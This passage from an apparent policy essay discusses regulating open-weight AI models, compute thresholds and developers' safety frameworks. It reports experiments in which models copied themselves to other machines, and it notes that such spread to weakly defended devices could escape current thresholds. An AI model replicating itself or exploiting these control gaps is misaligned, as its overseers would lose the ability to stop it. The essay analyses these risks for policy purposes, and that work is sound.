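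Congress has considered giving the government broader powers. A July House bill would let it shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senate negotiators later drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A hosting company could carry out a shutdown order within hours. For an open-weight model, the order could stop official downloads and commercial hosting, but copies on private disks would remain usable.

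The most specific proposals target Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November a report by two House committee chairs urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that an existing order already excludes DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The Trump administration has also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but it has so far not restricted or punished the Chinese developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

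None of these proposals would directly stop someone from running Qwen on a gaming card. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act, one of these bills, to require more reporting of safety incidents.

### Why rules about training compute miss the home agent

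Several laws use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶. Training a dense model takes about

*K* = 6 × *N* × *D* operations

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 combines the two operations per parameter for reading a token with about four more for working out how to adjust the weights.

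Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models, would take about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little over half the EU's threshold and 6% of California's. A model small enough to fit on a gaming card can therefore fall below both, even though a newer model of that size copied itself to other machines in a third of Palisade's runs.

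The thresholds also get easier to avoid over time. If the number of parameters needed for a given score kept halving every three and a half months, as in the study that Osman cites, the computation needed to train on the same amount of text would also halve. Within a year, a level of ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take 10²⁵. Distillation adds to the problem because a small model can gain abilities from a larger one without repeating all of the larger model's training. Better runtimes, longer reasoning and new tools can also improve the agent after training.

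A computation threshold for running models would hardly be better. The 20-round task from the hardware comparison involves about 33,000 tokens, which take 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations with the same model. It would take more than three billion such tasks to use as much computation as training the model did. No computation threshold could distinguish a harmful task of that size from a harmless one, or from an evening of video games.

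Thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies have to test their models before release. They are easy to measure in advance and spare small developers. But they apply to the developer who trains the model, and that developer may have no further contact with it once it runs in someone's home.

### How developers' safety frameworks treat replication

The largest AI companies have written their own rules about which abilities call for stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such rules served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. Air and colleagues say that Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their rules over time. The companies' documents mostly support this.

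According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate on its own, version 2.0 reduced this to a checkpoint, and version 3.0 dropped replication from the list. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for replication. The threshold for misaligned systems might cover some cases, but it concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, and Anthropic expects it to apply first to models used inside AI companies.

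OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" from the categories that can hold up a release to those that need further research. Air and colleagues' conclusion that replication no longer holds up releases is correct for replication alone. OpenAI's definition excludes replication that depends on abilities in its other categories, such as hacking, so a model that spreads by breaking into well-defended systems could still trigger the cybersecurity safeguards.

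OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity level leaves a gap for weakly defended systems. Two tests for that level are whether a model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and whether it can automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Cheap TV boxes with open ports are not reasonably hardened, so a model might spread among them without meeting either test. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the framework's general approach for a related reason. He argues that a company that defends only against dangers it can describe in detail will miss others, especially with autonomous replication.

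OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, brings some of this back with a category for loss of control. At the category's highest level, a model can gain resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it. OpenAI calls most of the category's levels exploratory. In August the company was also preparing another version of its main framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

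Some Chinese researchers have kept replication as a main subject. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses it alongside cyberattacks, manipulation, deception and uncontrolled AI research. But testing whether a model can replicate doesn't commit anyone to withholding it if it can. The American frameworks also don't bind Alibaba or Z.ai, whose models replication experiments have used most.

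### Should developers publish highly capable weights?

People who want limits argue that a published model can't be recalled. If a hosted model proves dangerous, its provider can add a classifier or switch it off, but the developer of an open-weight model can only hope that people use it well. Their best evidence is how quickly dangerous abilities reach open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones in cyber skills. GLM-5.3 can already turn security fixes into exploits, and GLM-5.2 completed the full replication sequence in Anthropic's tests.

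The main reply is that limits in one country wouldn't remove these models. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. That shift is already under way in some markets. By May 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenRouter's users aren't typical, because most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy from those companies directly. But the figure shows that developers who can choose freely often choose Chinese models.

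Privacy is the argument for openness that matters most to owners of personal agents. In Han and Saikumar's comparison, only the fully local setup kept every sensitive item from the cloud model. Supporters of limits can answer that they want to restrict only the most capable models, which don't fit on home hardware. This answer will weaken as small models improve. Local models still complete fewer tasks than remote ones, so owners would gain from stronger open models.

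Open weights also let researchers study a model without the developer's permission. They can alter the model, repeat an experiment years later and publish a result the developer dislikes. The filtering experiment, for instance, required models that the researchers could retrain and attack as they wished. Some companies with closed models give outside testers access, but the companies decide who gets it and for how long.

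The economic case for open models rests on price and independence. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from China's Moonshot AI. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have signed a letter against broad restrictions on them, according to Lawfare. Many of the signatories profit from open models, while Anthropic would profit if there were fewer. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban and instead wants mandatory safety testing and chip-export controls. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a similar position on testing. It calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as closed ones.

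Defenders need capable models too. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Events in June support this argument. Anthropic's customers lost access to its strongest models overnight, and OpenAI limited early access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. GLM-5.2 was available to everyone else. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found it as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

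Attackers got the same model on the same day. Who benefits more depends on how quickly defenders can use it to find and fix flaws. A company with a security team may benefit more than attackers do, but most households have nobody to run such a model or patch their devices. The defensive argument is weakest for people who host agents at home, unless runtime maintainers and device makers find and fix the flaws for them.

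Before publishing a new model's weights, developers could offer it as a hosted service, watch how people misuse it, and let outsiders test the weights with the refusals removed. They would publish the weights only if the results were acceptable. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, also calls for technical safeguards, better preparation by society and new standards. A delay of a few months would give software maintainers time to fix the flaws that the model can find. The delay would achieve much less if another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime, so the policy needs the cooperation of the Chinese companies that now lead in open weights.
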